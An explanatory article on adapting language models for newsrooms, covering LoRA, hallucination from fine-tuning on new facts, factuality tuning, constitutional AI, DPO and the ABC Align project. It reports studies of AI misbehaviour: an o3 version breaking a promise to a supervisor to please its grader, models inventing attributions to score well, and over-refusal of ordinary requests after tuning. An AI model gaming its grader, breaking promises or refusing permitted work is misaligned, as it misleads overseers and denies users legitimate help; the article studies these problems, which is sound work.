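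This formula is not specific to journalism. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026), for example, uses the same loss to fine-tune a model for highway paperwork.

A large model stores its weights in many matrices. The method in *LoRA* (2021) leaves each original matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

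If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Engineers choose the rank *r*, which is usually small, and a constant *α* that scales the addition. Training changes only *A* and *B*.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the number of trained values as *r* times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 values. This is 0.78% of the 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 values that full fine-tuning would train. After training, engineers can permanently add the product to *W*, so the model runs as fast as the original.

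A small job can cost very little. *NewsScope* (2026) used a rank-16 run to train an 8-billion-weight model to extract claims from news articles. With 315 training articles, the run took 57 minutes on one modest processor, or about $15 of computing time. For Bonnier's much larger project, Borggren and colleagues used a rank of 256, which would mean training 12.5% as many numbers as the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains. All their experiments together took 6,500 processor-hours on high-end machines.

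### The News Reporter experiment

In *News Reporter*, Jain, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model on television news. They used transcripts of 2016 broadcasts from the news archive of the University of California, Los Angeles, including nearly 62,000 hours in English. They had an LLM write questions and answers from the transcripts, which produced 43,676 training pairs in English and 19,930 in French, Spanish, German and Portuguese. They used eleven months of the year for training and kept one for testing.

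They trained Phi-3-mini, an open-weight Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the fixed weights to save memory, and trained 17.8 million weights, about 0.5% of the total. Each training example included an instruction to act like a news reporter. They made one version from the English pairs and another from all five languages. Jain (2024), in *News reporter 3B LLM*, released the English version's weights through Google Summer of Code, a programme that supports newcomers to open-source software.

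The researchers tested the English version with and without retrieval from a database of transcripts. The database covers eleven months according to one part of the paper and one month according to another. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness, meaning agreement with a reference answer, and for relevance to the question.

| Model | Retrieval | Correctness | Relevance |
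|---|---|---|---|
| Original Phi-3-mini | No | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Original Phi-3-mini | Yes | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned | No | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning improved correctness by 0.12 without retrieval, but by only 0.07 when both the original and fine-tuned models used retrieval. On three general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as the original. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, its score fell from 66.5% to 50.4%, a serious drawback for a model meant to give reliable answers about the news. The five-language version fell to 43.5%.

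The gains are also hard to interpret because an LLM wrote both the training answers and the reference answers. The fine-tuned model had been trained on tens of thousands of answers in the same style, so it could score higher just by matching their length and phrasing. If the LLM misread a transcript, its mistake could become the "correct" answer. The LLM may also have used material other than news. One sample question, about the most common side effect of the stop-smoking drug Chantix, appears to come from a commercial.

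Jain and colleagues print one pair of answers, on the situation in Iran after the lifting of sanctions, and consider the fine-tuned model's answer more detailed and nuanced than the original model's. The reference answer gives little support for this judgement. It mentions high unemployment, a struggling oil industry and the sanctions still in force. The original model's answer mentions unemployment, but the fine-tuned model's answer mentions none of the three. A more convincing test would have journalists write the questions and check the answers against the recordings without knowing which model gave them.

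### Why imitation teaches form more readily than truth

The loss measures how closely the model's predictions match the published text, whether they differ from it in fact or in style. Predicting "Monday" where the story has "Tuesday" raises the loss, but predicting "added" where the story has "said" can raise it just as much. Style also recurs in almost every example, so the model sees thousands of examples of how a paper attributes quotations, but it may see the day on which a mayor resigned only once.

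*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between factual accuracy and low loss with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that always answered "idk, probably Paris?" would be right, but its loss would be extremely high because the training text almost never phrases the answer that way. A model that spread its probability over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones such as Antarctica, would probably have a much lower loss.

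Training on finished stories may also teach a model to make unsupported claims, even if every story is true. Suppose the input is a press release about a factory closure and the output is the story a newspaper published. The reporter rang the union and learned that 340 people would lose their jobs, a figure the press release left out. To reduce its training loss, the model has to give some probability to "340", although nothing in the input supports it. After thousands of such pairs, it may learn to include a number of job losses in any story about a closure, whether or not the input gives one.

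Research on summaries tests this reasoning fairly directly. The XSum dataset uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as a summary of the rest, although openings often contain details that the rest doesn't repeat. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports that 76.9% of the sampled openings contained something that the rest of the article didn't support. Most of the models trained on these pairs often added unsupported details too. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) reports that many of the unsupported details in the openings were names and quantities.

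The models also misrepresented what the articles did contain, more often than the BBC's sentences did, so the pairs were not the only cause. Even so, a newsroom that builds its pairs by cutting the headline or first paragraph from each story risks repeating the mistake in XSum.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a Google model to answer short factual questions without any documents to consult. They first asked the original model each question many times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

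The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. They did little harm while it had learned only a few, but as it learned more, it got worse at answering other questions. The researchers found that a simple equation fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Accuracy is a percentage, *k* is the number of known facts the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and *u* is the same ratio for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. The worst results came from training sets that contained only unknown facts. If the researchers stopped training early, the model could still answer 96% of the questions it had originally answered reliably, but after 50 passes through the data it could answer only 56%.

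News consists largely of facts that are new to a model, so the result is a warning for newsrooms. But it doesn't fully confirm the reasoning about press releases, because the model had no source to work from and the experiment measured how much it forgot, not how often it added details to a story.

Later work suggests that the kind of new fact matters as well as the number. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. When all the training facts of one type were new, the models' accuracy on facts of that type they already knew fell by more than half. Even a few new facts reduced accuracy a lot if the training data included no known facts of the same type. Adding some known facts near the end of training restored much of the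 lost accuracy. A newsroom could easily train a model on only new facts of one type, for example by using profiles of a newly elected council.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 2024 result with open-weight models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed steady when they trained on known facts alone. They traced much of the damage to interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city with a realistic name was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities. Even a million new facts did almost no harm when they used random codes instead of names, but a news archive is full of ordinary names.

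The best remedy tested was self-distillation, which penalises the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy. This cut the fall in accuracy on old facts to about two points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. LoRA and other methods of restraining the weights were less effective, leaving accuracy on the old facts at 78% to 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

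Another result from Kaplan and colleagues may be more useful to a newsroom that wants to teach a model its style and leave the facts to retrieval. They trained only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to one another. The model learned to answer in the required format but picked up only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones stayed at 93%. They tested a small model on short answers, so the method would still need testing on house style.

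### Reducing invented details

The simplest remedy is to train only on pairs in which the source supports every claim in the output. An editor or a second model can list the claims in a story and look for each one in the input. If a claim isn't there, the newsroom can add the document it came from to the input or delete the claim from the story. In the factory example, it would add the reporter's notes from the call to the union or delete the mention of 340 job losses.

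*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence for this approach. Thulke and colleagues removed training examples that were unfaithful to the documents supplied with them, and the resulting model kept more closely to its documents. Part of the check is easy to automate. *NewsScope* includes a program that flags any number in the output that doesn't appear in the source article, and a newsroom could run it on its training pairs. An editor would still have to look for missing attributions, such as a dropped "the senator said", because the program wouldn't detect them.

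Becker and colleagues tried another approach for questions that come without documents. They broke each training answer into claims and questioned the original model about each one. If the model didn't reproduce a claim consistently, they rewrote the answer without it. On 500 requests for biographies, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model whose claims were supported 36% of the time. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers raised this to 56%, but the model declined 252 requests, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. For news, the method would often delete the facts that made the story worth publishing. It makes more sense to supply those facts in the input, so that the model doesn't have to rely on its training for them.

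A newsroom can also include training examples that decline to answer. One might pair a question about when a minister resigned with documents that don't give the date, and a response that says the date is missing. But such examples may not work if the rest of the training data encourages guessing. Becker and colleagues trained three models on sets that each contained 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, and varied how much of the factual content in the answers the original model already knew. The model trained on known claims declined to write 214 of 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the model trained on an even mixture and 4 for the model trained on unknown claims.

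The model trained on the rewritten answers also refused too often, turning down 30 of 541 ordinary instructions, most of them for creative writing. Pairing the same question with a document that does contain the answer might help a newsroom's model learn when to reply.

Tian and colleagues developed factuality tuning, which trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of examples to imitate. They sampled ten answers from the model for each biography and six for each medical question. GPT-3.5 broke each answer into separate claims, and a smaller model checked the claims against Wikipedia. An answer's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair became the preferred one. The researchers then used these pairs for preference optimisation.

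Factuality tuning made Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, more accurate. After supervised fine-tuning, its average biography contained 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect claims. After factuality tuning, it contained 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect. The average number of errors in an answer to a medical question fell from 6.8 to 3.5. The researchers had used the same scoring method to build the pairs and measure the results, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. To check, they asked people to judge biographies from the Llama 1 versions, and accuracy by that measure rose from 58% to 85%.

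Another version of the method needed no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, asked the model the question 20 times and treated a consistent answer as a sign of truth. This reduced errors in biographies almost as much, but it is a poor fit for news. A model that learned the name of the previous pope could give that name all 20 times, and the outdated answer would get a high score.

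A newsroom could score answers against its source documents instead of Wikipedia. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies a similar method to summaries. Summaries suit this method because a program can compare each one with its source article.

Length is a known weakness. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out doubtful claims, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can exploit this by writing much less. *Mask-DPO* (2025) makes the training more precise by having the model learn only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. Tuning can also harm style. Tian and colleagues noticed that their tuned models wrote simpler, more direct sentences, which an editor might like, but sometimes gave the events of a person's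 life out of order.

### What newspaper text adds to a model

Newsrooms often have only small sets of training pairs. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation, for example, used a set of 897. Training on the plain text of a whole archive is a much bigger job, but gives the model many more chances to learn each fact. To measure the value of such text, the Mímir project trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each and tested them on 28 tasks in Norwegian, including reading comprehension, summarising and translation.

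The researchers trained a model from scratch without the protected books and newspapers, then trained it further on different collections. Training on about nine billion words of newspapers raised its average performance by 6.37%. Non-fiction books raised it by 3.22%, and fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The fiction model had as many extra training steps as the newspaper model, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain from newspapers.

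A newsroom is unlikely to see the same improvement, because it would almost certainly start from an existing model. When the project started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model trained mainly on English, adding the protected material made very little difference. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B had already been trained on so much text that more added little, or that its undisclosed training data included similar material. The replacement models, trained without the disputed billion words of newspaper text, also performed about as well as the ones they replaced.

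Bonnier's results are more encouraging, perhaps because Borggren and colleagues tested their models on newsroom tasks. They started from existing Mistral models. In trials with a 3-billion-weight model, training on news alone lowered the average score on six tasks from 39.7 to 37.0, while adding general Swedish text, English text and computer code raised it to 41.5. They then used this mixture and LoRA to train an 8-billion-weight model, whose score on general-knowledge quizzes rose from 60.1 to 71.4. A very large archive can therefore teach a model facts, even though a small set of pairs does this badly.

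Training on plain articles can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. To restore it, the researchers subtracted the weights of Mistral's original model from those of its instruction-following version and added the difference to the weights of their own model. The resulting model scored higher than Mistral's instruction-following version at writing opening paragraphs (35.0 to 32.0) and summaries (49.9 to 46.3), and slightly higher at headlines (29.8 to 29.3).

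Each model had three worked examples in its prompt, so this comes close to the comparison a newsroom would want before fine-tuning a model for style. But the writing scores measure how many short strings of letters and words the output shares with the journalists' version, so a headline can score well and still be false. The comparison also leaves out the much larger commercial models that a newsroom could use instead. Borggren and colleagues accept that automatic scores can't show how useful the models are in practice, and plan to work with journalists on a human evaluation.

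## Turning editorial standards into training feedback

Training a model to imitate finished stories does not teach it that omitting an attribution, such as "the senator said", is a worse mistake than choosing a dull verb. Feedback can teach this, because a judge comparing two answers can prefer the one with the attribution. Paying journalists to make thousands of comparisons is too expensive. In constitutional AI, a model makes most of the comparisons, using principles that people write.

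### The method step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, instead of giving a stock refusal. They started with a model they had trained on human feedback solely to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything.

In the first stage, they gave this model prompts designed to provoke bad answers. One was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommended an app. They then told the model to identify how its draft was harmful, unethical or illegal. It wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. When they told it to rewrite the draft without the harmful content, it advised against hacking.

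They repeated the criticism and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. A model had written about three-quarters of the prompts. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh model on the original prompts paired with the revisions, leaving out the criticisms. They also added ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the judge, used a randomly chosen principle to pick the better one. The researchers recorded the probability the judge gave each answer, so a 60–40 judgement counted for less than a 95–5 one. They then trained a preference model on these judgements to score any answer, and used reinforcement learning to make the assistant write answers that scored higher.

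The judge made all the comparisons about harm, but the preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. A newsroom that used only a model's judgements would go further than the original experiment.

People who compared the assistants found the one trained with this method less harmful than those trained on human feedback and about as helpful. It almost never dodged a question. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions usually improved the answers. With large models, skipping the criticism and going straight to the revision made almost no difference to the harm scores.

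In one printed example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery shop. The first revision removes the advice and suggests food banks. By the fourth round, the criticism is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned children. The fourth revision drops the statement that theft is illegal. A newsroom that ran too many rounds could remove a correct and relevant fact from a story in the same way.

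The experiment aimed at harmlessness, not factual accuracy. The app in the wifi example is fictitious, but a criticism under that principle has no reason to mention this, because the principle covers only harm. Bai and colleagues expected that the method could also change a model's writing style or tone, or make it add caveats to some kinds of advice. Those changes are closer to what a stylebook covers, and are probably the easiest part of a newsroom's standards to teach this way.

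### Training on pairs of answers

Reinforcement learning is complicated to run, because it involves several models at once and the assistant has to keep writing new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train directly on the pairs, with no separate preference model. For one pair, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

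Here *x* is the input, *y*₍w₎ is the preferred answer and *y*₍l₎ is the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability *p*₍θ₎, and the reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage, gives it *p*₍ref₎. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant *β* sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. With a higher *β*, a smaller change in probabilities is enough to reach the same loss.

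At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The preferred answer is then about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. With *β* at 0.1, the number inside *σ* is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since *σ*(0.5) is 0.62, the loss falls to −log 0.62, or about 0.47.

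The method also gives more weight to the pairs the model still gets wrong. The weight is one minus the value of *σ*, so here it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model's writing degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the preferred answer had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected one by 6, the gap would still be 5 and the loss would still be 0.47, even though the model would be less likely to write the answer the judge approved. The lost probability would go to other answers, which nobody had compared. A newsroom therefore can't tell from a falling loss whether its model writes better stories, and has to read what the model writes.

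### From an editorial standard to a usable principle

Editorial standards are written for people who already know the job. Under *Accuracy*, a standard of the American public broadcaster PBS, accuracy includes "placing facts in sufficient context" so that the public is not misled. *Section five* (2021) of the UK regulator Ofcom's code requires broadcasters to report news with "due accuracy", and the BBC promises the same in its editorial guidelines. "Due" means roughly what is appropriate to the subject and the programme. Experienced producers learn from colleagues how much context is sufficient and how much accuracy is due, but a judge model would have to guess, and its guesses might differ from one pair to the next.

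The remedy is to replace the vague word with a test that the judge can apply to the documents it is given. *C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing constitutions, includes a similar step that turns general rules into plain statements about what the assistant should do. PBS helps by listing ways facts can lack context, such as a quotation that doesn't reflect what the speaker was asked. Media Helping Media's *Accuracy in journalism*, a training guide, adds the duties to attribute doubtful statements to the people who made them and to check background information from archives or the internet before repeating it. These duties might translate as follows.

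| Editorial duty | Principle for the judge | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Give sufficient context | Prefer the answer that keeps the period and the comparison the source gives for each figure | The source document |
| Reflect what the speaker was asked | Prefer the answer that doesn't present a quotation as a reply to a different question | The full interview |
| Attribute doubtful statements | Prefer the answer that names who made each disputed claim | The source document |
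| Check background information | None that works on wording alone | Further reporting |

A narrow principle is easier to apply but covers less. A story could state the period a company's profit covers and the previous year's figure, but omit that most of the profit came from selling a factory. That story would still satisfy the first principle in the table. A newsroom could write more principles to fill such gaps, but a longer list isn't necessarily better. *C3AI* reports an effective constitution that used only 15 of 58 candidate principles, and Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had little effect on how harmless the revisions were.

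Principles can also conflict. For interviews with 11 British journalists, Komatsu, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *AI should embody our values*, drew up a list of 16 journalistic values, including both attribution and anonymity, from the codes of Reuters and the Associated Press and a well-known book on journalism. If a constitution always favours the answer with a named source, the judge will prefer a draft that names a whistleblower whose name is in the reporter's notes. The principle needs an exception for confidential sources, and reporters have to mark those sources in their notes for the exception to work.

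Drawing one principle at random for each comparison doesn't settle such a conflict, because some pairs would teach the model to name the whistleblower and others would teach it not to. This mattered less in the original experiment because many of its 16 principles were variations on the same theme. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes an alternative that gives each principle its own preference model. The principles can then be quite specific, and an editor could see that a draft scored well on attribution but badly on context. However, the newsroom would have to train more models and would still have to decide how much each score counts.

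The last row of the table is the most serious problem. PBS expects producers to question their own assumptions about a subject, and Media Helping Media expects reporters to check what they find. A model revising a draft can add "according to the company", but it can't contact the company to check the claim. Putting such duties into the constitution could do harm, because if the judge scores answers higher when they appear to have been checked, the model can score well by writing that the newspaper has confirmed a figure when nobody has. It is safer to leave these duties out of the constitution and assign them to a reporter.

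### Drafting the rules with editors

Much of what editors know about their standards isn't written down. They can recognise a bad sentence but may not be able to state the rule in advance. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) tried to draw out this knowledge in two workshops, each with four senior editors, at a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a chatbot. In the first workshop, a general discussion, the editors raised concerns about outdated articles and an overly academic tone, but nothing specific enough to build into the system.

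For the second, the researchers gave the editors 20 real exchanges with a prototype, and each editor chose three answers and edited them as they would any other text. The group discussed the edits and drew up a list of values and rules. The researchers then showed the editors four answers that had deliberately been produced in unsuitable styles, including one that imitated social media, with emojis. The editors could change whatever they liked, but they had to justify each change with an entry on the list, or amend the list if no entry covered it.

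A newsroom could copy that last exercise. If an editor makes a correction that no principle explains, the constitution has a gap. Each edit also provides a preference pair, with the draft as the rejected answer and the edited version as the preferred one. Twelve edited answers are far too few for training, but they would make good test cases for the judge.

The workshop produced five values and twelve rules. The values include respecting readers' time and not talking down to them. The rules include opening with a paragraph that summarises the answer, defining essential concepts and avoiding figurative language. The unsuitable answers were especially useful because they helped the editors express their dislike of chatty phrasing and any direct address to the reader. The editors had not managed to put this preference into words before, even though both workshops had already discussed style.

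They also found that brevity could conflict with context. One answer, about a form of neurodivergence, was factually correct but left out information that readers would need to avoid a negative bias. The editors generally wanted short answers but agreed that this one should be longer. Part of the solution was to put a brief conclusion first and the detail below it.

Nearly all twelve rules concern how an answer reads. One requires examples to come only from the source material, but the project had already addressed accuracy more broadly by restricting the chatbot to answering from the encyclopedia. The researchers applied the rules mainly through prompt instructions and limits on the output format, and didn't train the model on them. The paper therefore offers a good way to write a constitution but no evidence about training on one, and it doesn't measure whether the new answers contained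 fewer errors.

Enni and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that management owned the project and could override the editors' rules without asking them. The researchers suggest requiring a formal editorial process for any change to the standard, and having editors meet regularly to review the system's answers.

### An invented example: two libraries

Suppose a council paper states that councillors will consider closing two of the town's nine libraries. A model that turns council papers into short news items writes, "The council will close two of its nine libraries." The constitution contains this principle: "Identify anything the draft presents as decided that the source presents as a proposal."

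The model compares the draft with the paper and writes a criticism. The paper describes a proposal that councillors have yet to discuss, and the draft reports it as a decision. The model then revises the sentence to "The council will consider closing two of its nine libraries."

In the method of Bai and colleagues, this revision would become a training example for the first stage. The preference pairs would come later, when the fine-tuned model wrote two new items from the paper and the judge chose between them. A newsroom can take a shortcut and use the revision as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one. The judge or an editor should still confirm that the revision is better, because the criticisms in the original experiment were often wrong.

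This pair is good training material because the two sentences are similar. Both begin with "The council will", so those words have the same probability in each and cancel out of the loss. The training signal comes almost entirely from the choice between "consider closing" and "close". Supervised fine-tuning on the revision alone would raise the probability of every word in it without identifying "close" as the mistake.

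If the cautious sentence wins in every pair, however, the model may learn to write "will consider" regardless of the source. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it similarly began adding stock reassurance to its answers, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The newsroom would therefore also need pairs in which the council has already voted and the draft wrongly reports the closures as only a possibility.

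Now suppose that the official who wrote the paper miscounted, and the town has eleven libraries. The judge has only the paper, so it can't detect the error. It will approve "nine" because the source supports it, and reject "eleven" as an unsupported claim. The judge is working as intended, since a newsroom normally wants its model to stick to the source. But this kind of feedback can teach a model to be faithful to a document, and the story will be only as accurate as that document.

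Letting the judge retrieve more evidence would catch many such errors. It could look up the council's list of branches, find eleven and flag the difference, much as a reporter would. But the list may be out of date, or the newspaper's earlier stories may have copied the wrong number from the same official. If no document has the right number, somebody has to ask the council.

The model also needs the same evidence as the judge. If the judge is given the list of branches and the model is given only the council paper, training will reward the model for writing "eleven" when nothing in its input supports that figure. This would repeat the problem in the factory story with 340 job losses. Given both documents, the model could learn to write that the paper puts the number of libraries at nine but the council's website lists eleven, which would be more useful to a reporter than either number alone.

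### Tests on small models

A newsroom that trains its own model will probably use a small one, but the largest model in the original experiment had 52 billion weights. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the method with Llama 3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. Zhang had the model criticise and revise its own answers to harmful questions, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the results. For the second stage, GPT-4o judged pairs of answers, and Zhang used about 5,000 of these pairs for direct preference optimisation.

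The training made the model safer, reducing the success rate of attempts to get a harmful answer from 71% to 42%. But the model's average score on a test of ordinary conversation fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss came in the second turn of each conversation, where the score fell by 19%, compared with 3% in the first.

Zhang attributes the lower score to refusals of toxic questions. Refusals probably don't explain all of it, because the test consists mostly of harmless requests, such as writing and mathematics tasks. The score may also have fallen because the trained model sometimes couldn't finish an answer and kept repeating its polite closing sentences. Zhang traced this to the first stage, in which many of the model's revisions ended in strings of repeated emojis. The model learned the repetition and applied it to whole sentences.

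Zhang concludes that the ability to improve in this way emerges only in larger models. Testing one model of one size can't establish that, and the explanation Zhang found suggests a simpler cause, that nobody had cleaned the training data. A newsroom could remove such revisions with a short program before training. It would also need to look for less obvious patterns, such as a stock phrase the model adds to every revision.

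The starting model also seems to matter. Chacón Menke (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-criticism on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, after removing their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Self-criticism clearly reduced harm in the models based on Llama but helped the others less.

Both studies measured harmful answers, so they provide little evidence on whether a small model can recognise an unsupported claim. That task may be harder, because the model has to compare two texts closely instead of noticing offensive content in one. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation's experiments with its own editorial principles are more directly relevant.

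### When the judge is wrong

Models don't reliably find their own mistakes. *RealCritic* (2025) compared models' first answers with their answers after self-criticism, mostly on mathematics and science. The average change ranged from a loss of 5.1% to a gain of 3.3%. The best result was a 24% gain on college mathematics by o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. But all the models, including o1-mini, did worse after self-criticism on two sets of specialised questions, by 10% to 35.6%. Current models are much stronger, so these figures shouldn't guide a choice of judge today. They still suggest testing the judge on the newsroom's own subjects, since a model that criticises well in one field may make answers worse in another.

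The pattern of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose it gets 500 of 5,000 pairs wrong. If the errors are random, they will mostly weaken the training. But if they share a cause, for example that the judge favours answers with more attributions even when the source doesn't contain them, the model will learn to invent attributions.

A model might also learn to seek the judge's approval itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. This tendency is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

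To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish without it.

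The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so it was the belief about honesty that changed its behaviour.

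The researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop in a program. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on. Its choices changed much less when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. This makes it unlikely that the model was just becoming more obedient to everyone.

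Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that this matters when the grader is imperfect because the model may pursue what looks correct instead of what is correct. If the judge gives higher scores to stories that name a source after every claim, a newsroom model might learn to name one whether or not that source made the claim, and its stories would get worse as its scores rose.

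The result may not carry over to a newsroom's own training, because OpenAI's run was vastly larger than training on a few thousand pairs of news items, and in direct preference optimisation the model doesn't keep producing new answers for a grader. But a newsroom can guard against the problem with fairly little work by setting aside some stories that the judge never scores and having editors check the model's work on them against the documents. If the judge's scores improve and the editors' don't, the model has probably learned to raise its scores without improving its work.

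### The constitution already in the model

A model may have learned other principles before a newsroom adds its own. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses it to produce training text and to rank answers. The constitution relies more on general principles and the reasons for them than on rigid rules, though it keeps a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic also aims for Claude to have high standards of honesty.

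Some of this overlaps with what a newsroom wants, so a general model may follow part of an editorial constitution before anyone trains it to. As with house style, the right comparison for a trained model is therefore a general model with the same principles in its prompt.

The two sets of principles can also conflict. A model whose maker trained it to avoid offensive content may soften a slur in a court report, even though the exact word is the point of the story. The newsroom's pairs would have to counteract that earlier training.

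The maker's principles can enter a second time through the judge. Zhang used GPT-4o to judge a Llama model's answers. A newsroom that uses a commercial model as its judge will get that model's habits along with its reading of the editorial principles, and where a principle is vague, the judge is likely to follow its maker's training. A newsroom can avoid inheriting principles from the model it fine-tunes by starting from an open-weight model that has not been trained on instructions or feedback, as Bai and colleagues did with their own model. It would then also have to teach the model to follow instructions, which is a much bigger job than teaching it house rules.

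## What the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's experiments showed

Researchers at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster, have tried to combine fine-tuning on material drawn from news with feedback based on the broadcaster's own principles. *ABC Align* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attempt, which used two small open-weight models that are now far behind current ones. The scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design still matters because a newsroom that copied it with a newer model would run into the same problems.

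### Why the researchers kept it small

The ABC had enough text to consider training a model from scratch. Its digital articles alone came to more than a billion tokens (words and parts of words), and it was digitising more than 90 years of archives. Seneque and colleagues thought training on this text would probably produce a capable general model, which was optimistic, since Bloomberg had 363 billion tokens of its own for BloombergGPT. They decided against it because it was expensive and they risked having to maintain a single model while the field advanced. They wanted a method they could repeat on whichever model was best at the time, without depending on one supplier.

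The idea of using a small training set came from LIMA, a 2023 paper from Meta about a model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. LIMA proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge during its original training, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, a few hundred examples might be enough to teach a model a broadcaster's preferences.

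General training sets often include posts from sites such as Reddit. The ABC's researchers didn't want to have to explain to an audience member that a biased answer came from a model trained on Reddit threads. The ABC's own articles seemed a better starting point because they had to meet its editorial standards when they were published. Writing the training examples would have taken too much of the editorial staff's time, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo to write them.

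### From news articles to 897 pairs

The researchers gave GPT-4-turbo one article at a time and told it to find a reasoning problem in the article, write a complex question about it and answer the question step by step. Neither the question nor the answer could refer to the article. For example, it might have turned a story about a town's shrinking reservoir into a question about how long the water would last at a certain rate of use. This produced 897 questions and answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

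To make preference pairs, GPT-4-turbo rewrote each answer twice, once to bring it closer to the ABC's AI Principles and once to make it depart from them. Both prompts included two human-reviewed sample questions and answers from an internal search tool. The version meant to follow the principles became the preferred answer, and the other became the rejected one.

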